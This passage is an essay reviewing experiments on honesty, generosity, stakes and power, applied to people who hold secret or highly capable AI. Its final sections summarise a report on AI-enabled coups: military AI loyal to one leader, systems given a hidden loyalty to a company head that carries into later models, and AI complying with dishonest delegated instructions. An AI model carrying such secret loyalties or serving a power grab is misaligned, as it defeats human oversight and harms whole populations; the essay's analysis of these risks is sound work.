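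In Tilburg, on the other hand, people really could have kept the money in secret. But the envelope had the volunteer's name on it, so keeping his money would have been close to theft. Half the households sent it on, although nobody was there to make them. Someone with secret AI might similarly feel no duty to share the gains with strangers but still be unwilling to steal from them. The other half kept ten euros that they knew belonged to somebody else, or at least didn't send it on.

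### The feeling of being watched

People may behave better when they merely feel watched, but the evidence is mixed. Haley and Fessler (2005) found that people gave more in a dictator game when their computer screen showed a stylised pair of eyes. Nettle and colleagues (2013) pooled a small number of dictator games and concluded that eyes made people more likely to give something but did not increase the average amount. Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled many more experiments in two meta-analyses and found no reliable effect on generosity. Dear and colleagues (2019) looked instead at antisocial behaviour, such as littering, and found less of it in front of the eyes.

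If pictures of eyes affect behaviour at all, they seem better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. Preventing bad behaviour matters more for the question of AI, since hacking is more worrying than stinginess. The effects are small and uncertain, but everybody knows that a picture can't report them, so these results don't show that real observers have a weak effect.

Power could have the opposite effect to the eyes, by making people care less about what others think. Powerful people have less reason to worry about a bad reputation, because others find it harder to punish them. Psychologists tested this in three experiments with about 300 people each. They tried to make some participants feel powerful, mostly with the recall task, and asked everyone how much they agreed with statements such as "I do not consider what others say about me".

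The first two experiments couldn't test whether power changes how much people care about their reputation, because recalling having power didn't make participants feel more powerful. It did in the third experiment, where people who recalled having power rated their sense of power at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.37 in the control group. But the two groups' concern for reputation was almost the same, at 5.10 and 5.00. In all three experiments, the correlation between feeling powerful and caring about reputation was close to zero (between −0.06 and 0.05).

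On this evidence, feeling powerful doesn't make people stop caring what others think. But the researchers said they might have studied the wrong thing. A bad reputation is harmless if the other person can't punish you, yet remembering being a powerful boss doesn't necessarily make someone feel safe from anybody in particular. The researchers suggested experiments in which some participants really can't suffer any consequences. Those participants would be much more like the shepherd, and like someone whose AI nobody knows about.

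### AI with and without a record

When people use an AI model through a company's website, the company receives every instruction and may log it. Running a model on their own machine lets them avoid this. The closest parallel in the die-roll experiments is whether a record of the true roll exists.

Abeler and colleagues tested this with 288 people, who each drew a number from 1 to 10 and were supposed to receive that many pounds. Some drew a chip from a real envelope, and nobody else could know the number. The others drew a chip on a computer, which recorded the number. They each chose a desk with nobody watching and found an envelope of ten one-pound coins there. They were supposed to take as many coins as the number they drew, then leave without meeting a researcher. The researchers later compared the coins left at each desk with the computer's record. They could tell whether someone at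 a particular desk had taken too much, but not who it was.

People claimed considerably less when the computer recorded the draw. Nobody could be punished for lying in either version, so fear of punishment is a poor explanation, unless people doubted the promise of anonymity. They seem to have disliked somebody knowing for certain that a lie had been told. About 60% of those who lied anyway took all ten pounds.

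An AI company's log should restrain people more than this, since the company can usually connect it to an account and a payment card. Gerlach and colleagues also found less lying in experiments that could expose individual liars. But a log deters only people who think about it, and most users probably expect nobody to read theirs. The log may also contain little evidence if the user gave only a vague order that looks innocent.

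People can also choose situations where nobody can check what they did. Joe, Leif and Uri describe an experiment by Hilbig and Zettler (2015) in which German students won money if a die showed a particular number. They could roll it in front of the researcher for a prize of two euros, or in private for one euro. An honest person should always choose the larger prize, since the odds are the same. But 47% chose to roll in private, and all of them claimed to have won. About a sixth of them would have rolled the right number by chance, so Hilbig put the share of liars at 39%.

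Nearly half the students paid for privacy, though its only advantage to them was that they could cheat. People have other reasons to want privacy when they use AI. A doctor may not want to send patients' records to another company, and a hobbyist may enjoy running the model at home. So we can't assume that 47% of people with unlogged AI are misusing it. But if logs deter people from serious wrongdoing, those most determined to do it have the strongest reason to find a model without them. The people who stay on the company's website would then look better behaved than AI users in general.

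Running a model privately doesn't by itself hide its effects. In Plato's story, the ring hid the shepherd, but everyone knew that the king was dead and who had taken his throne. If a person's AI locks a hospital's records, the hospital will notice immediately and the police will look for whoever did it. Somebody who wants to control an industry will eventually have to do so openly. Secrecy protects the user best when the victims don't know anything has happened, for example when an AI reads a rival's private messages or takes a few cents from each of a million accounts. So the most dangerous uses of AI may not be the easiest to hide, although hiding the preparations for them could matter a great deal.

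### Fear and habit

At least when the temptation is small, the experiments count against Glaucon's view that only fear of being caught keeps people honest. People who rolled dice in private could not be caught, but they still gave up most of the money they could have made by lying. In the cardboard-box experiment, some people gave a stranger a few dollars even though they could never get credit for it.

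But people may be honest in secret because they have spent their lives among others who can see them. A child who lies to friends loses them, and an adult who cheats customers gets a bad reputation, so most of us learn to be honest without working out each time whether someone is looking. Hoffman and her colleagues similarly said of their own experiments that people bring their experience and reputations from the outside world into the laboratory. If honesty is a habit that other people keep up, the perhaps one hour that a participant spends unobserved is too short for it to fade.

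Some evidence suggests that honesty is sturdier than this. Abeler and colleagues found that people didn't lie more with repetition. They also tested whether people copy other liars, by leading one group to believe that 41% of earlier participants had claimed the high prize and another to believe that 62% had. The second group was no more likely to claim it (49%, compared with 55% in the first). This is evidence against the idea that people lower their standards when they think others have, although the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

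All of this took place within single sessions, but a person could have private AI for years and go without the corrections that other people normally provide. Someone who is rude or unfair in public soon hears about it from the person they wronged, while the victims of a secret fraud don't know whom to complain to. The wrongdoer could ask an AI system for its opinion, but the answer might well be reassuring.

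Keeping a capability secret also takes some lying. A man who secretly earns his living from AI has to lie to his friends for years when they ask about his work, and the die-roll task involves nothing like that. These lies might make further lies easier, or he might find them so unpleasant that he stops keeping the secret.

Most people with secret AI would still live largely in the open. They would have families, neighbours and probably colleagues, and would need to be honest with them most of the time. If honesty is a habit, this would give them plenty of practice. The risk is greater for a person who also stops needing others, because neither fear of being caught nor everyday life would then keep the habit going. Secrecy and not needing others could easily come together, since the same AI that lets someone work in private also replaces the people they used to work with.

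None of the participants in these experiments held power over anyone or had much to gain, so we can't learn from the results how secrecy and great capability would combine. But the results do count against Glaucon's claim that a just man and an unjust man would act alike if both had rings. In the experiments, people with the same secrecy behaved very differently. One person kept all ten dollars and another gave away nine, and one household posted the envelope while another did not. If this is also true of people with powerful AI, secrecy would make some of them dangerous and make little difference to others, and the people around them would have trouble telling which were which in time to prevent harm.

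## Do moral choices change when the stakes become very large?

In experiments where people could secretly lie about a die roll, most gave up a few dollars to stay honest. A person who can use AI to do the work of a company or a state might have to give up a fortune, or control of a country, and many of us would expect them to cheat instead. Suppose cheating bothers a man as much as losing €10 would. He won't cheat for €5, but he will for €20, and if cheating never bothers him more than that, he will cheat for every larger prize too. On this view, experiments with small prizes make people look more honest than they are.

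But a larger wrong may also feel worse. Someone who keeps an extra euro of change may be horrified at the idea of keeping a stranger's savings. If cheating always bothers someone one and a half times as much as the prize attracts them, they will never cheat, however large the prize. If their discomfort starts low and grows faster than the prize, they will cheat for small sums but not for large ones.

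Economists usually raise the stakes by offering a bigger prize, which increases the temptation, meaning what someone could gain by doing wrong. The harm, meaning what other people could lose, is separate and probably matters more to a person's conscience. In the die-roll task, the researchers are usually the only ones who lose more when the prize is bigger. But more money in a stranger's wallet raises both temptation and harm, because the finder gains exactly what the owner loses.

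With AI, a person's gain from a choice could be much larger or much smaller than the harm it risks to others. An engineer who skips the tests to save an afternoon gains almost nothing but might break software that hospitals rely on. A founder might save a company worth billions by hiding a fault that would probably never hurt anyone. Experiments with larger prizes raise the personal gain, so they are better evidence about the founder than about the engineer.

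### Sharing larger sums

The ultimatum game works like the dictator game, except that the other person can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger sums, with 3,233 participants in all.

In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share when there was more to divide. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, so the average person with the larger sum was less generous than roughly 56% of the people with the smaller one (50% would mean no difference). In the ultimatum game, the difference was almost zero (0.02). The researchers suggest that people don't dare to offer less when a refusal could cost them a lot. If so, the dictator game is the better guide to people with powerful AI, who may not need anybody's agreement.

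But most of the larger sums were not very large. In the median study, the top stake was $20 in the dictator game and $100 in the ultimatum game. Dictators' generosity fell more in studies with a bigger gap between the smallest and largest sums, and the researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in the stake would reduce it by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues used larger amounts in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021). They asked 516 students at a Jesuit university in Spain what share of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. The students had to commit before the draw.

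| Prize | Average share promised | Average amount promised | Students who promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 48% | €2.40 | 21% |
| €100 | 26% | €26 | 35% |
| €1,000 | 22% | €220 | 18% |

The share that students gave more than halved, mainly because very few gave everything away when the stakes were high. Only 2% did so at €1,000, about 30 percentage points fewer than at €5. About as many gave nothing at €1,000 as at €5, and around 10% split the prize equally at every level. Studies that use small sums are therefore likely to overstate how many people would give away a large one.

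The researchers couldn't explain why 35% gave nothing at €100. They tested that group online in the first week of Spain's coronavirus lockdown and the other two in classrooms, so the middle row is the least reliable. The students also didn't know their chances of winning, and it may be easier to promise €220 from a prize you don't expect to get.

Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, avoided this doubt by studying people who really had the money. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, including Kenya, Indonesia and the United States, with almost no conditions. On average, people spent over $6,400 to benefit others, including nearly $1,700 given to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others,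 although the researchers had expected the public group to be more generous.

This is the best evidence that ordinary people remain generous with a life-changing sum, since $10,000 is a great deal of money in Kenya. But nobody in the study got a smaller sum, so we can't tell whether people would have been more generous with $100. Spending that benefits others may include spending on one's own family, so the $1,700 is easier to compare with the Spanish students' promises. Even the people who kept their spending private knew that researchers would learn about it and that the money was a gift from someone generous.

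### Refusing an unfair share

Large stakes also affect the people who might resist. In the ultimatum game, people often refuse a very low offer, giving up a little money to punish somebody they think is greedy. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they still do so when refusing is expensive. Villagers in northeast India played with 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). A day's wages were about 100 rupees, so the largest sum was worth around 200 days of work. The researchers worded the instructions to encourage low offers, because otherwise there would have been too few to study.

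People in ultimatum games were less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the paper, reports that people rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one in 24 at the highest stakes. People also offered a smaller share with each increase in the stakes, although the amount in rupees rose.

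Villagers refuse low offers less often at high stakes because refusing costs them more. Turning down 10% of 20 rupees costs about ten minutes' wages, while turning down 10% of 20,000 rupees costs 20 days' wages. The villager may be just as angry in both cases. Only 24 games were played at the highest stakes, so the exact refusal rate is uncertain, but a fall is what one would expect.

Someone whose AI produces enormous wealth may not need to be fair to get other people's consent. They could offer everyone a tiny share of it that is still worth years of income, and most people would take it. The offer might leave everyone better off, but those who accepted would give up their main way of objecting to the division.

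### Split or steal

On the British television show Golden Balls, two contestants ended each episode by secretly choosing to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, they got nothing. A contestant who cared only about money would never do worse by stealing.

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied a game show with jackpots averaging more than $20,000 and found that contestants cooperated surprisingly often for such large sums. They attributed this to a "big peanuts" phenomenon, in which a sum that would matter a lot in ordinary life looks small to contestants who have been thinking about bigger ones.

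Temptation may depend partly on what a person compares the prize with. A founder used to thinking in billions might cooperate over a million as readily as most people do over a restaurant bill. The same habit could also make other people's losses look small, so the founder may not see why the owner of a ruined shop is so upset.

Contestants who stole broke no rule, and millions of viewers could see what they had done. The show is therefore evidence about selfishness in public, not about how people would behave if they could take the jackpot unseen.

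van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues (2015), in *Standing United or Falling Divided?*, studied another game show, in which three contestants had to agree on who would get which of three unequal shares of a large sum. Those who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, made fewer concessions and took home more. Ideas of fairness therefore survived the large stakes, but they were ideas that favoured whoever had contributed most. People who feel they have earned what their AI brings in could reason the same way.

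### Wallets with money in them

People's fears about the powerful have more to do with dishonesty than with a lack of generosity. One of the largest experiments on honesty had a result that few people expected. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries. They varied the amount of money in the wallets and recorded whether the people who received them contacted the owner.

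According to Scientific American, people reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. When the researchers raised the amount to $94.14 in three countries, people reported 72% of the wallets. The University of Michigan, where Cohn works, says that money increased reporting in 38 of the 40 countries. Neither ordinary people nor professional economists had predicted the increase.

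The researchers explain the result partly by concern for the owner and partly by people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. Keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it has $94 in it than when it has no money. We would expect this result if discomfort grows faster than the prize, at least up to $94. Witnesses and security cameras made no difference, so fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain the result.

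The wallets may not have been much of a temptation. The people who received them were at work, and a stranger had just handed them the wallet and seen their faces. The study didn't test people who find a wallet in an empty street. Even the largest amount was under $100, which many people wouldn't risk their job for. To separate the owner's loss from the finder's gain, the researchers also compared wallets with and without a key in three countries. A key is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else, and people reported the wallets with a key more often. If people were honest partly because of the owner's loss, they would be less likely to resist a crime that enriched them without visibly hurting anyone.

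### Lying for fifty dollars

Earlier experiments also suggested that people become more honest as the prize grows. People who reported how many number puzzles they had solved in private cheated a little when each puzzle paid 10 or 50 cents, and not at all when each paid $2.50 or $5. Mazar and colleagues (2008) concluded that as the reward grows, the discomfort of lying rises faster than the benefit.

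Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, suspected that fear of being caught also kept people from lying. A student who can win $50 by lying may wonder whether the researchers can check. They therefore varied both the size of the prize and the chance of exposure in one experiment with 1,200 people in 16 groups of 75.

In the ordinary version, participants rolled a die in private and won the prize if they reported a five. In the mind game, participants first thought of a number from one to six, then rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Even someone who saw the roll could not tell whether a participant was lying, because only the participant knew the number. In another version of the mind game, a second participant got the prize if the first reported no match, so a lie that won the prize took it from someone else.

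| Prize | Claimed to have rolled a five | Claimed that the roll matched their number | Claimed a match when someone else would lose the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| $5 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| $20 | 33% | 41% | 49% |
| $50 | 23% | 49% | 49% |

If everyone had been honest, about 17% of each group would have won. Excluding these winners, about 8% of those who could gain by lying did so for $50 in the ordinary version, compared with 39% in the mind game. People lied more in the mind game, and they lied more there when the prize was larger. The size of the prize made no significant difference in the ordinary version.

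Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this with a simple rule. A person lies if

gain − cost of lying − fear of exposure > 0

A person's discomfort with lying stays the same as the gain grows, while the fear of being caught grows faster than the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lying bothers a student as much as losing $10, and that her fear in dollars is the square of the gain divided by 50. In the ordinary version, she doesn't lie for $5 (5 − 10 − 0.5 = −5.5). She lies for $20 (20 − 10 − 8 = 2) but not for $50 (50 − 10 − 50 = −10). In the mind game she can't be caught, so she lies for both $20 and $50. Someone who saw only the ordinary version would think her conscience grew stronger when the prize got very big.

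This changes how far we can rely on Abeler and colleagues' finding that larger prizes hardly affected lying. Kajackaite and Gneezy note that the finding depended largely on their own results from the ordinary version, in which people could still worry about being found out.

The evidence for the effect of the prize is not overwhelming. With 75 people in each group, chance could easily move a figure by ten percentage points, and in the basic mind game people lied less for $20 than for $5. The trend is clearer when the two mind games are combined. Kajackaite and Gneezy also mention an experiment in which people in Germany tossed a coin at home and reported the result by telephone. People cheated very little even though nobody else could know the result, and the researchers don't claim to know why.

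Harming someone else clearly held people back only when the prize was $5. At that level, significantly fewer people claimed a match if another participant would lose the money (29%, compared with 47%). The differences at $1, $20 and $50 were not significant, and neither was the overall difference. People also lied more when the other participant had more to lose, whereas in the wallet study larger sums made people more honest. This may be because the money in the wallet already belonged to somebody, while the other participant had only a chance of winning. People may feel more like thieves when they take what someone has than when they take what someone would have got.

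In the mind game, most people did not lie even for $50. They may have been unwilling to lie at any price, or $50 may not have been enough. When Kajackaite and Gneezy asked more than a hundred people at a seminar, all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the cost. The researchers wonder what people would have done for $500.

Whether people think a lie is allowed also seems to matter. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues (2013) in which participants played a chief executive reporting a company's earnings. A false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while an honest one paid between 0.3 and 1.5 francs depending on the round. As the payment for honesty fell, the share of participants who lied rose from 18% to 79%. They knew from the instructions that the false report was legal. Someone with new AI capabilities will often act where no law applies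 yet, and may just as easily treat a harmful choice as permitted.

Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018) tested cheating and giving together in *High stakes*, and their subtitle summarises the result: "A little more cheating, a lot less charity". The other experiments show roughly the same pattern, with large stakes reducing generosity more reliably than they reduced honesty.

Real life is rarely as private as the mind game, as Kajackaite and Gneezy admit. It also usually becomes less private as the sums grow, because auditors and detectives are far more likely to look for a missing $50 million than a missing $50.

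### Windfalls and spoils

Almost all of this money came from researchers, donors or television producers. The participants hadn't taken it from anybody, and Larney and colleagues deliberately left out experiments in which people had earned it. Participants who kept $10 in a dictator game were keeping a windfall, unlike political dictators, who keep what they have taken from other people.

In a variant of the dictator game, the money starts with the other person and the dictator decides how much to take. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) combined 39 experiments of this kind, with 7,262 decisions, and found that dictators left the other person with more money than they did in the standard game, where they decide how much to give. People seem to mind taking a dollar more than failing to give one, which might be reassuring.

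In one of the studies analysed by Larney and colleagues, Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) tested both giving and taking with either 100 or 10,000 Bangladeshi taka, about one day's or 100 days' wages. When people had to give, those with the larger sum were much less generous, by 1.10 standard deviations. When they had to take, the larger sum made no clear difference (−0.10). Each version had only about 45 people, so this is only weak evidence that high stakes make people less generous with their own money without making them greedier for other people's.

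The taking games still used money that the researchers had handed out a few minutes earlier. No player lost wages, a house or the right to vote. Researchers can't ethically arrange for people to rob each other of a year's income, and the blogger who summarized the Indian experiment had doubts about it because its instructions encouraged villagers to make offers that could lose them that much.

It is also unclear how many people with powerful AI would see themselves as taking anything. Someone who uses AI to drive every competitor out of a market may think they earned the profits and that the competitors' workers should have adapted. If people in the taking games and the wallet study held back because they would have felt like thieves, that restraint would not prevent harms that don't feel like theft.

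### From a thousand euros to a billion

We would have to assume a lot to draw conclusions about really large prizes from the Spanish students' promises. If we plot the share they gave against the logarithm of the prize, each step along the scale means ten times as much money. €5 is at 0.7, €100 at 2, €1,000 at 3 and a billion euros at 9. The students' choices therefore cover 2.3 steps, and we would have to assume that the line continues for another six.

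The straight line that best fits the three averages is

share given = 54% − 11.6 × log₁₀(prize in euros)

This line falls by 11.6 percentage points with each step and reaches zero at about €47,000. But the share fell steeply between €5 and €100 and only gently after that, so one could instead draw a line through the last two points, which falls by about 4.2 points with each step. One could also assume that the share keeps falling by the same proportion as it did from 26% to 22%, or that it has stopped falling. The table shows what each assumption implies.

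| Assumption | €1,000 (largest prize tested) | €10,000 | €1 million | €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share stays the same | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| It falls by the same proportion with each step | 22% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| Straight line through the last two points | 22% | 18% | 9% | −3% |
| Straight line through all three points | 19% | 8% | −15% | −50% |

The same three averages are compatible with someone who gives away €220 million of €1 billion and with someone who gives nothing. The negative numbers are meaningless as shares because the students couldn't give less than nothing. People outside the laboratory can take what belongs to others, but the students never had that choice, so −50% is not a forecast of theft.

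In a study by Dwyer and colleagues, people who received $10,000 gave nearly 17% of it to charity. That is close to the 18% in two rows of the table, though these participants differed from the Spanish students in almost every way. If we count everything that benefited other people, the share rises to 64%, far above the figure in any row.

The formula that Larney and colleagues fitted to their dictator games has the same problem. The largest increase in stakes in any of those games was a hundredfold, while going from $10 to $1 billion is a hundred-million-fold increase. For that increase, the formula gives a drop in generosity of 1.9 standard deviations, which would make the average person with $1 billion less generous than about 97% of people with $10.

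The falling lines can't hold for every prize size, because a share can't fall below zero. The flat line isn't much better, because it assumes that generosity stopped changing at the largest prize the researchers could afford. Even the last measured change, from 26% to 22%, is uncertain, since it wasn't statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Millionaires' real donations would be a better guide than any of these lines.

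We know more about how large stakes affect sharing a gift than about how they affect wrongdoing. Experiments on honesty have used much smaller stakes. The largest prize for lying in Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiment was $50, and the fullest wallet in the lost-wallet study held $94.14. A billion dollars is about ten million times as much as that wallet held.

Behaviour may also change as the stakes grow. An extra million means less to someone who already has a hundred million, so the temptation of money may level off while the harm keeps growing. This would make very wealthy people safer than we would predict from trends at smaller stakes. But the temptation wouldn't level off for someone who wants to remake a country, because each additional part of the country is as useful to that plan as the one before.

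Large stakes can also give people a justification for doing wrong. Nobody can claim that they cheated a psychologist out of $5 for the good of humanity. But a person who could gain control of a government may sincerely believe they would use it to cure diseases or prevent a war, and a few lies or a stolen election may seem minor in comparison. The same conscience that would stop them from cheating for $50 might then encourage them to lie or steal the election. The laboratory prizes were all too small to create this temptation.

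Control of a government has no proper place on the scale, because its value to the person who holds it isn't mainly money. If we valued it at a year's spending by a large state, say a trillion euros, it would be at 12, nine steps beyond the largest prize the students could win. Control of a government also changes the rule that Kajackaite and Gneezy proposed. In their experiment, a larger prize made people more afraid of exposure, and that fear kept some of them honest. Someone who takes over a state also takes over the police and the courts that would investigate how they did it, which would remove that fear.

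## Does more power, over more people, corrupt more?

Acton thought that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which implies that more power corrupts more. If he was right, a person who can use AI to do the work of a state should worry us far more than Kipnis's managers, who became a little contemptuous of their workers. Most experiments compare only two levels of power, so they can't test whether the effect keeps growing.

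Great power could be dangerous even if Acton was wrong that power corrupts, just as a three-year-old with an adult's strength would be dangerous. We need evidence from psychology to claim that power on a larger scale makes people worse, but we only need to know what people are able to do to claim that the same people do more damage with it.

### One follower or three

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied how much power leaders had and paid people real money. In the first of two experiments, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with either one or three followers, who were in the same room but had no say and didn't know who their leader was.

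A leader who changed nothing got 220 points, and each follower got 190 (100 points were worth $5.60). Leaders could give up 10 points to make everyone's payment equal, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also choose to take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180 in total. The researchers counted leaders as corrupt if they took extra points, because this left the group with less overall.

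| Estimated share of leaders who took extra money | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Having more followers and having more options each raised the share by about 20 percentage points, and together they doubled it. The same results could come from people whose character hadn't changed, so they are weaker evidence for Acton than they look.

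The researchers kept the followers' total loss at 60 points whether there were one or three of them, so that leaders with more followers would not also gain more money. A single follower therefore lost almost a third of their 190 points, while each of three lost about a tenth. The researchers acknowledge that leaders may have taken more from three people because it hurt each of them less.

The fourth option raised a leader's maximum gain from $2.80 to $8.40. The larger gain alone could have tempted more leaders, although larger gains are also one of the things that power brings.

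In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do, and told them the results. Only about 3% thought a responsible leader would take extra money. Every leader began with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers, and after ten they also got the option of taking much more money. The other 96 continued as before.

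The researchers estimated how likely a leader was to take extra money in all five decisions of a stage. For leaders whose power grew, the probability rose from 20% to 25% with the two extra followers, and then to 39% with the fourth option. For the others it stayed between 13% and 15%. The first rise was not quite significant on its own (p = 0.06).

Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader wouldn't take extra money, 81% of those with more power took extra money at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53% of those with less power. Leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test took less at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone.

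### Why the effect might level off

Bendahan and colleagues explain their prediction with a simple model. Slightly simplified, a leader's satisfaction is

satisfaction = money received − *d* × money taken beyond what others find acceptable

Here *d* measures how much breaking the rule bothers the leader, and the researchers assume that it falls as power grows. If *d* is 1.2, taking an extra dollar bothers him as much as losing $1.20, so he takes only what others accept. If power lowers *d* to 0.8, taking an extra dollar bothers him only as much as losing 80 cents, so he takes as much as his options allow.

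Once *d* is below 1, lowering it further doesn't change what this leader does, because he already takes everything he can. If he then does more harm, it is because he has more options, not a weaker conscience. More power could still corrupt people whose *d* started higher, until everyone took the maximum. In this model, damage can keep growing without limit even after corruption has reached its maximum.

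The researchers didn't measure *d*, and three followers are far too few to show whether the effect levels off. Someone who used AI to reach a million people would affect more than 300,000 times as many people as the most powerful leader in the experiment did.

### How people weigh harm to a crowd

Economists have tested larger groups in games where one person decides how many units of a good to provide (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016, *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded*). Each unit benefits the decider, a poorer person or both, and costs each payer in a group a fixed amount. Unlike the followers in the Swiss experiment, each payer therefore loses as much in a large group as in a small one.

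The groups had 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers. Deciders provided less when there were four payers than when there was one, so they did care about the payers. But on average they provided no less with 32 payers than with four. In one game, each unit gave one point to the decider and one to the poorer person, and took one point from every payer. With 32 payers, deciders provided 5.6 units on average, so two people gained a total of 11.2 points and the payers lost a total of 179.2.

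An earlier version of the study, *Us and Them* (2014), tested 383 students in Munich with groups of 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers. The result was the same beyond three payers, even when the decider gained nothing, so greed can't be the whole explanation. The people who did this weren't unusually mean either. In the later study, about a quarter of those who had shared most generously with a poor person also took the maximum from the payers when the cost was large and spread over many people.

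Schumacher and colleagues suggest that we can easily imagine being one other person but not a whole group, so we think of a typical member and ignore how many there are. This would also explain why the Swiss leaders took more from three followers than from one. A leader who thought only about a typical follower would see a loss of 60 points when there was one follower and 20 when there were three, and would feel less guilty about the smaller loss.

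If people judge a wrong by how much the typical victim loses, someone with AI and an ordinary conscience could do enormous harm. A developer who wouldn't take $1,000 from a neighbour might take half a million dollars by adding a hidden 50-cent charge to an app with a million users, because each user would lose so little.

The researchers tested groups of up to 40, and people may pay more attention to a million victims, if only because journalists and courts would. The payers were also anonymous, and participants had little chance of being the person whose decision counted, especially in large groups. That could have made their choices feel less serious. But if participants had acted as though giving cost them nothing, they would probably have been more generous in simple sharing games when the group was larger, and they weren't.

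### When more victims seem like a lesser crime

In a paper published online in 2010, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell made the stronger claim that a crime can seem less serious when it has more victims. They called this the scope-severity paradox. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, their first study had 60 participants and compared a crime with three victims to one with 30. People thought the crime with 30 victims was less severe and recommended less punishment for it.

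According to Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010), the result occurs because large tragedies don't move people the way small ones do. The researchers also studied 133 court cases, and ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press than Mass Genocide* reports that juries awarded lower damages when more people had been injured.

Sixty people is a small sample for such a surprising result. The court cases are more realistic but harder to interpret, because cases with many plaintiffs may involve milder injuries or a company that can't afford to pay everyone. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* (Konis, 2016) reports that other research has repeatedly found a similar effect of numbers. Repeating the first study exactly with several hundred people would be more convincing.

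How much weight people give to the number of victims also depends on how researchers ask the question. Geiser (2022) asked people to set prison sentences for pairs of crimes, such as killing one person and killing three people while driving drunk. People gave more similar sentences when they considered the worse crime first. They were also more likely to punish both crimes equally when asked which deserved less punishment than when asked which deserved more. The paradox may disappear when people compare a small crime directly with a large one.

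These people were all judging somebody else's crime, and we don't know whether criminals judge themselves the same way, though it would be strange if they were stricter with themselves than strangers are. If the public does react this way, that is a problem in itself, because the anger that normally restrains powerful people wouldn't grow with the damage they do. A landlord who ruins one family might face more anger than a founder whose product makes a million people slightly poorer.

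### The people who could refuse

In these experiments, the people affected by a decision never had to carry it out. Outside the laboratory, people who wanted to affect many others have usually needed many helpers. A king needed soldiers to conquer a province and officials to tax it, and a company needed engineers and accountants to cheat its customers. Any of these helpers could refuse or tell someone.

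*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives several examples of how leaders can be restrained by the people they rely on. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, senior officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and companies behave better when they fear that an employee will report them. Even dictators need the support of groups such as the army.

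We can see how much this matters with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a plan needs several helpers and fails if any of them refuses. If each helper decides independently, the chance that it goes ahead is

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − chance that one person refuses)^number of helpers

| Helpers needed | If 1 in 20 would refuse | If 1 in 3 would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 5 | 77% | 13% |
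| 10 | 60% | 2% |
| 50 | 8% | less than 0.1% |

A plan that needs 50 helpers will probably fail even if only one person in 20 would refuse to take part. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that nobody refuses rises from 8% to 77%, even though neither the person in charge nor anyone else has become more corrupt.

In real life, people don't decide independently. A plotter picks helpers who seem loyal or greedy, and one helper's refusal may encourage others to refuse. But finding reliable helpers is risky, because the plotter has to reveal part of the plan to people who might report it. In the delegation experiments, most people refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions even over small sums, while AI models usually complied.

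The same applies to ordinary crime. A fraudster who needs other people to write convincing letters, build a fake website and answer the telephone has to share the money with them and trust them not to talk. Someone who can do all this with AI keeps the money and has to worry only about the victims and the police.

### An army that obeys one person

Davidson and colleagues apply this reasoning to governments. They consider AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and able to control robots that could replace soldiers. They argue that such AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, and they identify three risk factors.

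- **Loyalty to one leader:** A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are supposed to. The makers might not settle what it should do when an order conflicts with the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually the army might buy systems that take orders from him.
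- **Exclusive access:** A few people could have much more capable AI than anyone else. The cost of building the best models is rising, so fewer companies may be able to afford it, and a company that replaces its researchers with AI has fewer employees who can use its best models.

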